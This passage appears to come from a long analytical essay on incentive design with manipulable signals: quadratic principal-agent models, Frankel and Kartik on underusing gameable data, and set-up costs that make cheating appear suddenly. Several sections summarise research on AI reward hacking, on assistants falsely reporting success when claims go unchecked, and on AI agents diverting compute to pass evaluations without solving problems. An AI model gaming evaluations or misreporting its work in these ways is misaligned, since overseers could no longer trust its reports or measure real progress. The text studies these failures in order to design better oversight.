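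Few of the items matched what workers wanted. Only 6% of the items' weight in the ranking by desire for automation fell on kinds of work where people welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an aid, and 27–29% fell on valuable work where they wanted little or no AI. In a comparison of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items did worse on both welfare scores than at least one general-knowledge item. Supervised finetuning was the cheapest way to improve 50% of items, reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35%, and pretraining for 14%. A 10% improvement cost $385 for items at the 10th percentile of cost, $4,200 at the median and about $37,000 at the 90th percentile. After a correction for difficulty, HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, had about three times as much noise as the general-knowledge test MMLU.

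The cost ranking is less reliable than those figures suggest. One of the $385 items, about performing tricks with trained dogs, ranks 1,489 out of roughly 15,000, with a confidence interval from 194 to 13,373. Supervised finetuning is supposedly the cheapest way to improve it, but the finetuning examples in these models were all mathematics problems, so the slope for that item may well be due to chance.

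Haupt and colleagues say that they did not recover A, C, Σ and w. They estimated what they call proxies for the three forces and left the calculation of v* to future work. The proxy for C differs most from the quantity it stands for. A constant price per finetuning example describes a cost that rises linearly, whereas C measures how quickly the *marginal* cost rises. If the price were constant and scores also rose linearly, the laboratory would spend nothing on an activity until the reward exceeded the price, and then as much as it could, instead of responding gradually. The audit can flag an item that workers don't value, that costs a lot to improve and that gives noisy scores, but it cannot determine the item's proper weight.

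The rule for v* also assumes away distortion, because society in this model values the item scores themselves. The welfare gradient is therefore Aᵀw, while the signal gradient of the published score is Aᵀv. Setting v = w makes the two gradients identical and the angle between them zero, so risk is the designer's only reason to choose other weights. In this calculation, a laboratory that raised its score by training on leaked answers would add as much to welfare as one that built a better model. Since the rule gives more weight to items that take less effort to improve, leaked answers would raise an item's weight unless the designer noticed the leak and lowered w by hand.

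## What changes when the agent can manipulate the measured signal?

Diagnosis and rapport both help the customer somewhat, but the support assistant can also raise her rating in ways that don't, such as pleading for full marks or sending the survey only to customers who sounded pleased. The quadratic model can include these activities as further entries in a, and the formulas for a* and β* stay the same. But part of the rise in the signal now reflects no benefit to the customer, and the principal usually cannot tell which part.

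### Manipulation and narrow work

An activity counts as manipulation if its entry in m is positive but it produces none of the good that the signal is meant to track. It may also do damage. Hiding the survey from angry customers has a negative entry in g if the company then fails to hear about a fault. Pleading for marks may only annoy people, so its entry in g is close to zero.

Narrow work differs from manipulation because it produces some of the good. Rapport makes the customer's day a little better, and the bonus on ratings did harm in the earlier example only because the extra rapport drew effort away from diagnosis. Likewise, a teacher who drills basic skills is doing part of her job, but one who changes her pupils' wrong answers on a test is not. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether the principal would still want any of the activity if she stopped measuring, as the company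 would still want its staff to be friendly.

The word "gaming" usually covers both narrow work and manipulation. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, use it for moving effort towards whatever is easy to measure, exploiting classification rules so that performance looks better than it is, and shifting the timing of decisions to catch a temporarily high reward. The first is narrow work and the second is manipulation. The third is also manipulation when, for example, a salesperson books January's order in December and sells nothing extra.

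The equivalent term in AI, "reward hacking", has the same problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, lists several mechanisms under that name, including tampering with the environment a program runs in and neglecting unmeasured qualities, and advises against combining them into one rate. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) derives reward hacking from Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, on the grounds that any evaluation has fewer dimensions than the goal it stands for. This explains neglect well but tampering less well, since an evaluation could cover every quality the principal cares about and still rely on a timer that the model can reset.

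### One unit of work, a quarter of a unit of manipulation

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent has two activities, real work and manipulation. One unit of either raises the signal by 1, so m = (1, 1). A unit of work raises welfare by 1 and a unit of manipulation lowers it by 1, so g = (1, −1). The cost matrix has 1 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the marginal cost of manipulation rises four times as fast as that of work.

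The first-order conditions are a₁ = β for work and 4a₂ = β for manipulation. The agent therefore does β units of work and β/4 units of manipulation. The signal rises by 1.25β, of which 0.25β, or 20%, is false at every reward strength. Welfare rises by β − β/4 = 0.75β, and the effort costs ½(β² + 4 × β²/16) = 0.625β². Net surplus is therefore 0.75β − 0.625β², which reaches its maximum of 0.225 at β* = 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. If manipulation were impossible, the best β would be 1 and the surplus would be 0.5.

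Now suppose manipulation is harmless, so that g = (1, 0). The agent responds to any given rate as before and the false share is still 20%, but β* is now 0.8 and the surplus is 0.4. The best rate is still below 1 because the agent puts effort into manipulation, which produces nothing.

More generally, if c is the cost entry for manipulation and h is the harm per unit, the false share is 1/(c + 1) and the best rate is (c − h)/(c + 1).

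| Cost of manipulation c | Harm h | False share of the gain | Best reward β* | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.356 |

An auditor who finds that 20% of a gain is false cannot tell from that number alone whether the principal should pay 0.8, 0.6 or nothing. The right reward also depends on how much damage the manipulation does. If the manipulation is harmless, some reward is worth paying even when half the gain is false.

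Before subtracting the effort cost, the reward changes welfare by β(1 − h/c). This is positive only if c exceeds h, that is, only if manipulation is costlier to the agent than it is harmful to the principal. The comparison looks odd, because c measures how fast a marginal cost rises and h is a harm per unit. It works here because a unit of work has a cost entry, a welfare effect and a signal effect of 1, which fixes the units. For activities that don't interact, the general condition is

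g₁m₁/c₁ > hm₂/c₂.

Each side of the condition multiplies the welfare effect of an activity by how strongly the agent's use of it responds to the reward. Near the baseline, the effort cost is negligible, so the same condition determines whether a small reward raises net surplus. If the condition fails, no positive reward on this signal helps.

The principal can also make the signal harder to manipulate by auditing, which raises c₂, or by redesigning the signal so that each unit of manipulation moves it less, which lowers m₂. The false part of the gain is βm₂²/c₂, where m₂ is squared because lowering it makes the agent manipulate less and also makes each unit of manipulation move the signal less. Doubling c₂ in the harmful example cuts the false share from 20% to 11% and raises the best attainable surplus from 0.225 to 0.34. Halving m₂ instead cuts the false share to 6% and raises the surplus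 to 0.36.

### Why differences between agents destroy information

The company in these examples pays for effort, but other designers use a signal to get information. A search engine uses a website's text to estimate the site's relevance, and a bank uses a credit score to assess a borrower. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, asked how much weight such a designer should give to data that agents can manipulate.

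In their model each agent has a *natural action* η, which is what her data would show if nothing depended on it, and a *gaming ability* γ. She can inflate her data by b at a cost of b²/(2γ), so a high γ means cheap manipulation. The designer sees x = η + b and gives her an allocation βx + β₀, such as a place in the search ranking. Agents want a high allocation, so β is still the reward per unit of signal. The designer wants the allocation to match η and loses the square of any error. He does not care what the agents spend on gaming. (The full model also has a factor for how manipulable the data are in general, which is 1 here.)

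Frankel and Kartik's conclusion is that he should commit to using the data less than a regression would recommend. The argument runs as follows.

1. An agent who inflates her data by one more unit gains β and pays b/γ. She stops at b = βγ, so the designer sees x = η + βγ.

2. If all agents have the same γ, they all add the same amount. The designer subtracts it through β₀ and recovers every η exactly. There may be a great deal of gaming, and the agents pay for it, but he loses no information.

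3. If γ varies, the designer cannot tell a relevant site from a well-optimised one. Suppose site A has η = 2 and no gaming ability, and site B has η = 1 and γ = 2. At β = 1 they show 2 and 3, so the worse site looks better. At β = 0.4 they show 2 and 1.8, and the order is right again. The more the ranking depends on the data, the less the data reveal about relevance.

4. A naive designer collects data before any ranking depends on them, finds that x equals η, and sets β = 1. Agents respond, and a fresh regression now gives a lower slope. When η and γ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the slope is 1/(1 + β²). If he keeps re-estimating, he ends at the *fixed point* where the slope equals the weight he is already using, which is about 0.68.

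5. At the fixed point he is making the best use of the data he has, so a slightly lower weight costs him almost nothing in that respect. But it also reduces gaming, which makes the data better, and this gain is proportional to the size of the change. Lowering β by 0.01 from the fixed point removes about 0.0063 of the loss that comes from poor information and adds about 0.0004 from using the information less than fully.

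6. The best weight is about 0.59. With the agents responding to that weight, a regression gives a slope of 0.74, so the designer will always be tempted to raise it. If he does, agents game more and he drifts back to 0.68. He has to commit in advance to ignoring the regression.

The total loss in this example is (1 − β)² + β⁴. It equals 1 both when the designer ignores the data and at the naive weight, so a designer who forgets about gaming does no better than one who gives everybody the same allocation. Most of the improvement comes from re-estimating after agents have responded, which lowers the loss to 0.317 at the fixed point. Commitment lowers it by another 9%, to 0.289. When η and γ are uncorrelated, the best weight is never less than about 79% of the fixed-point weight, however easy the data are to manipulate.

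Commitment also requires market power. A single bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose business to banks that used them fully, so Frankel and Kartik treat the fixed point as a prediction for competitive markets. They suggest that admissions based on test scores will be less accurate when the college sector is more competitive.

If high-quality agents tend to be worse at gaming, the best weight can exceed 1. Weak agents then inflate their data more than strong ones do, which compresses the scores, and the designer needs a larger weight to spread them out again. The weight should still stay below the fixed point. This advice reverses only if the designer wants to measure something other than η. For example, an employer may value the effort that inflates x, or a college may think that skill at preparing for tests predicts good grades. In the example, if η and γ are uncorrelated,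 the designer should go above the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what he wants to measure. This fits the finding in Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) that stronger incentives reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

The size of the problem depends on how much γ varies. Björkegren and colleagues made one of the few attempts to measure this variation in the field, among Kenyan phone users.

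Differences between agents also make it harder for a principal to get balanced effort. Ederer and colleagues studied agents who each know which of two tasks they find easier, while the principal does not. If the principal publishes the weights on the tasks, no linear scheme gets both types of agent to work on both tasks, even if agents can choose from a menu of contracts. The principal may do better by announcing that one of two sets of weights will be picked at random after the work is done, because a risk-averse agent then works on both tasks as insurance. The lottery makes the agent's pay riskier, so it helps only if the agent is risk-averse enough to respond and the principal values balance enough to pay for the added risk. Keeping the weights secret discourages agents from neglecting a task, but it gives an agent who can fake both measures no reason to stop faking them.

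### When a false claim costs nothing

In the two-activity example, the agent does β units of real work however easy manipulation becomes. But as c falls towards zero, the predicted amount of manipulation, β/c, and its effort cost, β²/(2c), both grow without limit. At c = 0.01 and β = 0.6, the formula predicts 60 units of manipulation at an effort cost of 18, alongside only 0.6 units of real work. Real signals have a maximum, so manipulation is limited and its effort cost falls to zero as c does.

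*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models this case for AI assistants that work for one person over many tasks. The agent chooses a hidden effort e at a quadratic cost of ½cₑe², and more effort makes success more likely. It then reports success or failure. If the principal checks, the report matches the truth. If she doesn't, the agent reports whatever pays best, which is success whenever the bonus is positive. The principal then pays the bonus every time, so it gives the agent no reason to make an effort.

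The effort cost has the same form as before, but the reward has no effect on real work because a false claim of success replaces the outcome instead of adding to it. Once the agent has decided to make the claim, actually succeeding doesn't increase its reward. In the two-activity example, by contrast, a unit of work raised the signal by 1 regardless of how much the agent had already inflated it. Similarly, if free manipulation only added a fixed number of points to a rating, the agent would take them and still do β units of work.

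If the principal checks a share s of the claims, the agent's marginal reward for effort is s times what it would be with full checking. For example, if the chance of success is 0.5 + 0.3e, the bonus is 10 and cₑ = 6, the agent's best effort is 0.5s.

| Share of claims checked | Effort | Chance of success | Average bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 57.5% | 7.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 65% | 6.5 |

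The principal pays the most when she gets the least in return. She can make up for weak checking with a larger bonus, but only up to a point. In a version with two effort levels, Su finds that the smallest bonus that secures high effort is inversely proportional to s. Halving the checks therefore doubles the bonus, and without checks no bonus is large enough. The prospect of future work can also motivate the agent, but only because the relationship ends if the principal detects a failure.

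Su defines the *gaming rate* as the share of claimed successes that are false, and gives a proof that it cannot exceed 1 − s. The bound holds for the share of all claims the agent submits, but not under the paper's own definition, which excludes detected false claims. Suppose the agent succeeds at 10% of tasks, always claims success, and the principal checks half the claims (s = 0.5). Of every 100 tasks, 10 claims are true and 45 are false but unchecked, so 82% of the remaining claims are false, above the supposed limit of 50%. The error is largest for hard tasks, where a principal would most want to rely on the bound.

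In Su's simulations, a system that combines checking with other incentives cuts the gaming rate from 0.333 to 0.115. The simulated agents respond to incentives because he programmed them to, so the result shows that the system works as designed if real agents behave like the simulated ones. He also ran 240 trials with two real language models on tasks with checkable answers. Wording the prompt as an incentive had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Giving the agent more resources on the hardest kind of task raised success from 60% to 100%, but that is evidence about capability and has little relevance to false claims.

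### An AI agent that divides a fixed capacity

Manipulating the signal can also require the agent to give up real work. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models a firm that gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it. The agent values the firm's expected profit plus a *proxy score* from the unauthorised task, which rises at a diminishing rate with the capacity diverted. The model has no effort cost, so the cost of diverting a unit of capacity is the profit it would have earned.

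In Pinter's model, the owner takes the agent's objective as given instead of choosing β, so the closest thing to reward strength is ψ, the weight the agent puts on the proxy score. An agent with a low enough ψ diverts nothing despite its misaligned objective, whereas in the quadratic model even the slightest reward produces some manipulation. With no proxy score, Pinter's agent would devote all its capacity to useful work, and it cannot divert less than zero, so the first diverted unit already reduces its profit. In his numerical example, zero diversion is an equilibrium for any ψ up to 0.020.

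Each agent's choice also depends on what the others do. In the example, higher total diversion raises the probability of a common disaster that destroys 99% of output. Because the disaster would cut profits but not proxy scores, an agent that expects others to divert has less reason to do useful work. Falling wages have the opposite effect. When agents divert more, firms want fewer workers, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful computing becomes more profitable.

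At ψ = 0.023 there are three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity. With Pinter's parameters, the probability of disaster is about 14% in the best of them and 99% in the worst. The three equilibria differ only in the agents' expectations. A quadratic model with one agent and a fixed signal gives a single response to each reward, so it could not show multiple equilibria. A pilot in one firm would not show them either, because that firm's agent would be responding to the diversion in the rest of the economy.

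Raising the cost of manipulation also has a weaker effect here than in the two-activity example. If every firm pays for more verification, agents do more useful work, but this raises wages and makes useful work less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from computing capacity to verification can still raise welfare.

To gauge the magnitudes, he asked several frontier AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates imply a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured the weight that a deployed AI system puts on proxy scores, and the models he asked had no special access to it.

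### Which results need quadratic costs

Some of the two-activity results hold for any costs whose marginal values start at zero and keep rising, as long as the activities don't interact. Let φ be the false share of the *next* unit of signal gain when the principal raises the reward slightly. That unit contains 1 − φ of work and φ of manipulation, so it changes welfare by 1 − φ − hφ. It costs the agent β, because she pushes both activities to the point where another unit of signal costs her exactly what it pays. The principal should stop raising the reward where the two are equal, at

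β* = 1 − (1 + h)φ.

With φ = 0.2, this gives a best rate of 0.8 when manipulation is harmless and 0.6 when h is 1, as before. The derivation doesn't assume quadratic costs, so whatever their exact shape, manipulation brings the best rate below 1, and a small reward helps if (1 + h)φ is less than 1 at the baseline.

Quadratic costs keep φ constant, so a principal can measure the false share in a pilot at a low rate and use it to calculate the best rate. If real work becomes exhausting faster than cheating does, φ rises with the reward, and the pilot will lead her to pay too much. The 20% at every β, the 0.6 and the 0.225 all depend on the costs being quadratic.

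A separate assumption is that marginal costs start at zero. It fails for Pinter's agent, who does not manipulate at all below a threshold. It also fails when there is a fixed cost, such as the trouble of setting up fake accounts, which can make manipulation appear all at once.

Frankel and Kartik's formula for the data, x = η + βγ, requires quadratic gaming costs (or the direct assumption that agents respond in proportion to β). Their advice to underuse data is more general, as they show with an example in which x and η can only be 0 or 1. An agent whose true value is 1 always shows 1, and an agent whose true value is 0 can fake a 1 at a fixed cost c. Suppose half of the agents are of each type and c is 0.2. A designer whose reward for a 1 exceeds his reward for a 0 by more than 0.2 gets a 1 from everybody and learns nothing. If he re-estimates until he reaches the fixed point, he rewards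 a 1 by 0.5 and his average squared error is 0.25. If he commits to a gap of only 0.2, giving 0.6 to those who show a 1 and 0.4 to the rest, nobody gains by faking and the error falls to 0.16. All the fakers here face the same cost, so a ceiling on the signal is enough to lose information even without differences in gaming ability.

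## How accurate is the approximation when the true cost is not quadratic?

The response formula a* = βC⁻¹m is exact only if the agent's marginal cost rises linearly. Marginal cost may instead curve upwards, because an assistant runs out of patience, or downwards, because she gets quicker with practice. Suppose that the measured signal and the principal's welfare are both linear in the agent's actions, so that any error in the prediction comes from the cost.

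### The first error term

For extra diagnosis alone, the first term that the quadratic model discards depends on d = K‴(0), the rate at which the curvature c itself changes. With that term included, the assistant stops where

βm = ca + ½da².

When the reward is small, a is close to the quadratic model's answer, βm/c. Putting that answer into the last term and solving for a gives

a* ≈ βm/c − d(βm)²/(2c³).

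The second term divided by the first is the relative error of the quadratic formula:

dβm/(2c²), which is K‴(0)β/(2K″(0)²) when m = 1.

Once the assistant has moved the predicted distance, the curvature has changed from c to c + dβm/c. The relative error is half of this change divided by c, because the average change in curvature over the move is half the final change. The formula predicts too large a response if d is positive and too small a response if d is negative.

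The estimated error grows in proportion to β, so it also gives a rough upper limit on β for using the formula. A principal who can accept an error of 10% should keep β below 0.2c²/(dm). If the assistant's true cost is a² + 0.1a³, then c is 2, d is 0.6 and the limit is about 1.3 cents a point. At 3 cents, the formula predicts 1.5 extra minutes, but she adds only 1.26. The estimated error is 22.5% and the actual error is 16%, so the estimate is accurate enough to serve as a warning.

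At 20 cents, the formula predicts ten extra minutes, but she adds only 5.5. The correction term is so large that including it would change the prediction to minus five minutes. Outside the radius, the size of the correction term indicates that the formula has failed, but adding the term doesn't fix the prediction.

The best rate is still 20 cents. With one activity and no risk, the company wants the assistant to continue until her marginal cost equals the value of a minute, and paying her that value achieves this whatever the shape of her cost. But the company overestimates the surplus, which is 63 cents a ticket instead of the predicted 100. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for an agent whose tasks are each measured separately, the curvature of the cost affects the best rates only through the risk term, so it has no effect when there is no risk. When a single signal covers several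 activities, curvature affects the best rates even without risk, as the next example shows.

If the cost is symmetric around the baseline, d is zero and the leading error comes from the fourth derivative, e. The relative error is then e(βm)²/(6c³). Because it grows with the square of the reward, the formula stays accurate up to larger rewards, but its error increases more quickly after that.

For some costs the radius is zero. *A tale of a Principal and many many Agents* (2016) uses the cost c|a|ⁿ/n, where n can be any number above 1.

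For n above 2, the curvature at zero effort is zero, and the quadratic formula predicts an infinite response to any reward. For n below 2, the curvature is infinite, and the formula predicts no response at all. The agent actually chooses the effort at which marginal cost equals β. With c = 1 and n = 3, her effort is the square root of β, so raising the reward from 0.01 to 1 multiplies her effort by 10. With n = 1.5, her effort is β², and the same raise multiplies it by 10,000. Only n = 2 gives a response proportional to the reward. It is also the easiest case to solve, and *Dynamic programming approach to principal-agent problems* (2015) describes the quadratic cost in one well-known model as important for tractability.

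A fixed effort budget differs more sharply from a quadratic cost, since effort costs nothing up to the limit and is impossible beyond it. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021) compares the two assumptions in a model where a principal repeatedly assesses agents. If effort converts linearly into results, an agent with a budget puts all of it into one activity at each step, while an agent with a quadratic cost generally spreads her effort. A teacher could therefore get a student with a budget to only study and never cheat, but generally couldn't do so with a student who has a quadratic cost.

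### When work gets harder faster than manipulation

In one version of the earlier example, an agent can do real work or manipulate the signal, a unit of either raises the signal by 1, and manipulation does as much harm as work does good. Here manipulation still costs 2a₂², but work costs ½a₁² + ¼a₁⁴ instead of ½a₁² (the numbers are again invented). The new term doesn't change the curvature at the baseline, so the local model still predicts β units of work, β/4 units of manipulation and a welfare gain of 0.75β before subtracting the effort cost.

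The true first-order conditions are

a₁ + a₁³ = β (work)

4a₂ = β (manipulation).

At β = 2, the agent does one unit of work, since 1 + 1³ = 2, and half a unit of manipulation. At β = 10, she does two units of work, since 2 + 2³ = 10, and two and a half units of manipulation.

| β | Real work | Manipulation | False share of signal gain | True welfare gain | Local prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
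| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 20% | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.125 | 23% | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 27% | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 1 | 42% | 0.38 | 3 |
| 6.93 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 50% | 0 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 56% | −0.5 | 7.5 |

The local prediction is accurate at β = 0.1 but three times too high at β = 2, where the true gain peaks. The true gain falls back to zero near β = 6.9 and is negative at β = 10, even though the local model predicts a larger benefit at β = 10 than at any of the smaller values. This decline is not visible in the measured signal, which rises by 1.5 at β = 2 and by 4.5 at β = 10.

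The mix shifts because the marginal cost of manipulation rises at a constant rate of 4 per unit, while the marginal cost of work rises faster as work increases. The rate for work is 1 + 3a₁² per unit, which is 1 at the baseline, 4 when a₁ is 1, and 13 when a₁ is 2. A small increase in the reward therefore adds four times as much work as manipulation at the baseline, equal amounts at β = 2, and less than a third as much work as manipulation at β = 10. Welfare peaks at β = 2 because the effects of the extra work and the extra manipulation cancel there.

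The error was partly predictable from the error formula. With d = 0, e = 6 and c = 1, the relative error in the amount of work is about β², which passes 10% near β = 0.3. The error in welfare is larger than the error in work because the agent manipulates as much as predicted but works less. At β = 0.5, the agent does 15% less work than predicted, and the welfare gain is 20% smaller than predicted.

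Including the effort cost limits the loss from using the local model. Under that model, the best rate is 0.6 and the net surplus is 0.225. The true best rate is about 0.46, which gives a surplus of 0.171. A principal who pays 0.6 gets 0.159, less than predicted but only 7% below the true maximum. If she ignored the effort cost, her loss would not be limited in this way, because her objective would be 0.75β, which has no maximum.

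A non-quadratic cost need not change the mix of work and manipulation. Suppose that q = ½a₁² + 2a₂² measures the agent's total strain and her cost is q + q². Both activities then become harder together, so at every reward she does four units of work for each unit of manipulation, and 20% of the signal gain is false. At β = 10, the true welfare gain is about 1.4, far below the predicted 7.5 but still positive. If manipulation gets harder faster than work does, the local model underestimates the welfare gain. With a work cost of ½a₁² and a manipulation cost of 2a₂² + ¼a₂⁴, the gain at β = 5 is 4, against a prediction of 3.75.

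### A formula that needs its own answer

The best rate of 0.46 comes from the earlier condition β* = 1 − (1 + h)φ, where φ is the false share of the next unit of signal gain and the harm h is 1 here. With the quartic cost, φ depends on β, so the principal can't calculate the best rate directly, but she can find it by repeating the calculation. At the baseline, φ is 20% and the condition gives a rate of 0.6. At 0.6, φ is 30% and the condition gives 0.40. At 0.40, φ is 26% and the condition gives 0.49. Further repetition converges to the fixed point of 0.46, where the rate she pays equals the rate the condition gives.

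Haupt and colleagues find the same complication in their rule for weighting benchmark items. Under quadratic costs, the improvability matrix M in v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw is constant, so a designer could measure it once and calculate v*. In an appendix they allow the cost to have any smooth convex shape and scores to respond nonlinearly to spending. M then becomes M(v), which depends on how much the laboratory is already doing in response to the weights. If scores are linear in spending, with A as the matrix that turns spending into scores, then

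M(v) = A H⁻¹Aᵀ,

where H is the curvature of the cost at the laboratory's chosen spending. (If scores curve too, that curvature also enters.) The rule for the best weights becomes

v* = (M(v*) + rΣ)⁻¹M(v*)w.

The equation looks the same as before, but v* now appears on both sides. The effects of changes in noise or social value are also harder to reason about, because each change alters the weights, which alter the laboratory's spending, which in turn alters M.

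Measurements taken at one level of spending may therefore no longer be accurate once a designer uses them to set weights. The audit by Haupt and colleagues varied one kind of spending at a time around a baseline model, which was trained on 160 billion pretraining tokens and 100,000 finetuning examples without reinforcement learning. Such data can't show how the value of reinforcement learning changes when a laboratory also doubles its finetuning.

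The best weights satisfy the fixed-point condition, but other weights may satisfy it too. Take one benchmark item with social value w = 3 and a risk term rσ² = 1. Suppose the laboratory's marginal cost rises by 5 per unit of spending until marginal cost reaches 1, and by only 0.5 per unit afterwards, perhaps because the laboratory has by then built the tools it needs. At the baseline M is 1/5, and the formula gives v = 0.5. The laboratory then spends 0.1, where M is still 1/5, so the condition holds. It also holds at v = 2, where the laboratory spends 2.2 and M is 2. Net surplus is 0.15 at v = 0.5, falls to zero at v = 1, and rises to 1.5 at v = 2.

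Holmstrom and Milgrom state that their version of the condition is sufficient if the risk cost of getting more effort rises at an increasing rate. In this example, the risk cost stops rising at an increasing rate where spending becomes easier. Haupt and colleagues suggest that a designer can instead compare the total surplus at different weights, since this requires only the laboratory's best response to each. That avoids the false solutions, but the designer has to know or observe those responses over the whole range of weights.

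The derivation also rests on three assumptions about the laboratory.

- **It has a single best choice.** This rules out ties, such as a laboratory that would gain equally from a large pretraining run and from a large finetuning project. The weights alone would not determine what it does.
- **Its best choice moves continuously with the weights.** This rules out a tiny change in a weight that makes the laboratory abandon one plan for a distant one, which can happen when its payoff has several local peaks.
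- **Its payoff curves downwards at the best choice in every direction.** This rules out a flat top, where the curvature has no inverse and the slope of the response doesn't exist. A cost of a⁴ has this problem at zero effort.

If scores are linear in spending and the cost is strictly convex, the first two assumptions hold whenever a best choice exists. They are harder to satisfy when scores rise at an increasing rate, because that counteracts the curvature of the cost. The two-peaked surplus above satisfies both assumptions. The laboratory responds smoothly to every weight, and only the designer's problem has two peaks.

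### Extrapolating and re-measuring

A principal can measure the local slope once at the baseline and multiply it by the full size of the planned reward, but this assumes that the slope stays constant. If she instead raises the reward in small steps and measures the slope again before each one, using it only for that step, she needs to assume only that the slope doesn't change much within a step.

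In the quartic example, welfare rises by 0.75 per unit of reward at the baseline. A principal who extrapolates from that slope will expect every increase in reward to raise welfare. If she re-measures as she raises the reward, she finds slopes of 0.40 at β = 0.5, 0.17 at β = 1, zero at β = 2 and −0.10 at β = 4. She would then stop at β = 2, the true peak, without knowing anything about the shape of the agent's cost. She must measure welfare itself at each step, because the slope of the signal stays positive even after welfare starts to fall.

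Economists who study taxes face the same choice, and they often put an estimated elasticity (the percentage change in behaviour for a 1% change in price) straight into a formula for welfare. Kleven (2020), in *Sufficient Statistics Revisited*, points out that such formulas are exact only for infinitely small reforms, and that the effect of a large reform is the sum of the marginal effects along the way. He calculates that when a commodity tax rises from 10% to 30%, allowing for the changing tax rate makes the estimated welfare cost almost 80% larger, even if the elasticity stays the same.

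He proposes averaging the marginal effects at the two ends of the reform. In the quartic example, the slope is 0.75 at β = 0 and 0.17 at β = 1, so the average predicts a gain of 0.46 from moving between them. The true gain is 0.43, and the local approximation predicts 0.75. For a move from 0 to 10, averaging predicts a gain of 2.9, but the true result is a loss of 0.5, so two measurements are not enough for a move that large. Splitting the move into smaller steps makes the estimate more accurate. With slopes measured at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, the estimated gain at β = 2 is 0.51, and the true gain is 0.5.

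Kleven doubts that economists can often measure this correction well, because it requires the change in an elasticity and they already struggle to agree on the level. In practice, he argues, they assume that the elasticity is constant, which is as much an assumption about the shape of people's preferences as any in a fully specified model. He makes a related objection that formulas for the best tax use the elasticity at the optimum, which could be far from today's tax rate, so a current estimate is not enough to calculate the best tax. The principal made this mistake by calculating 0.6 from the false share at the baseline.

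A designer who re-measures the slope as she goes can also stop too early, even if every measurement is correct. In the benchmark example with two peaks, a designer who starts at zero and follows the slope will raise the weight to 0.5 and stop there, because a further small increase lowers the surplus. To discover that a weight of 2 gives ten times the surplus, she would have to try a weight above 1, beyond a range where each increase lowers the surplus.

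## When does the agent's behaviour jump instead of changing gradually?

An agent's payoff can have two peaks, as the designer's surplus did in the benchmark example, and a tiny increase in the reward can then move the agent from one peak to the other. The first-order condition can't rule out such a jump, because it only identifies a point where small changes in behaviour don't raise the payoff, and a large change may raise it a lot.

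### A cost that comes before the first unit

Take the two-activity model again, in the version where each unit of manipulation cancels the benefit of a unit of real work. Work still costs ½a₁², but now the agent has to pay a set-up cost of F = 2 before she can manipulate anything, perhaps to create a batch of fake customer accounts. After that, a₂ units of manipulation cost only ½ka₂², with k = 0.25. (These numbers are invented too.)

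If she manipulates at all, she continues until ka₂ = β, which gives 4β units. They earn her β²/k and cost β²/(2k) to produce, so she is 2β² ahead before the set-up cost. Manipulation is worth starting only if 2β² is more than F, which means

β > √(2kF) = 1.

| β | Real work | Manipulation | Signal gain | Gross welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
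| just below 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| just above 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6 | −3.6 |

At β = 1, welfare before effort costs falls from 1 to −3, and net surplus falls from 0.5 to −7.5. The measured signal also rises fivefold there, so a principal who watches only the signal will think the last small increase in the reward worked very well.

The principal will see no manipulation in any experiment below β = 1, however large and careful it is. At β = 0.99 the agent is only 0.04 short of breaking even on the fake accounts, but the principal observes only honest work, 0.99 units of it. Her data fit the quadratic model perfectly. The higher derivatives that gave a rough error limit for other costs are all zero here, so that check doesn't reveal the problem either. From the data she would calculate a false share of zero and a best rate of exactly 1, which is where the jump occurs. With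 a smaller set-up cost, the jump would come before she reached that rate.

The agent could miss the opportunity too. At β = 1.2, manipulation is profitable only if she does more than 2.1 units of it, so if she tries a small amount first, she loses money and stops. The jump therefore happens only if the agent considers large changes as well as small ones.

Lowering the reward may not undo the jump. If the set-up cost is a one-off and the accounts stay usable, she will manipulate by 4β units at any positive reward from then on. A reward of 0.5 produced a welfare gain of 0.5 before the jump, but afterwards it produces a loss of 1.5.

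A principal whose agents have different set-up costs may get some warning before most of them start to manipulate. If those costs are spread evenly between 1 and 3, the first agents start at about β = 0.71 and the last at about 1.22, so average manipulation rises steeply but without a jump. At β = 0.8, about one agent in seven is manipulating. If the agents are identical, they all start at the same reward.

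Georgiadis's review of the field, *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (2022), discusses Volkswagen, whose executives and engineers were promised lucrative rewards for meeting sales targets and ended up masking the emissions of their diesel engines. He suggests modelling the cheating as a second activity that harms the firm, as in the two-activity model. That captures the direction of the harm, but a set-up cost probably fits the case better, because once a company has written software to mask emissions, it can install it in one more car at almost no extra cost.

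### The first-order approach

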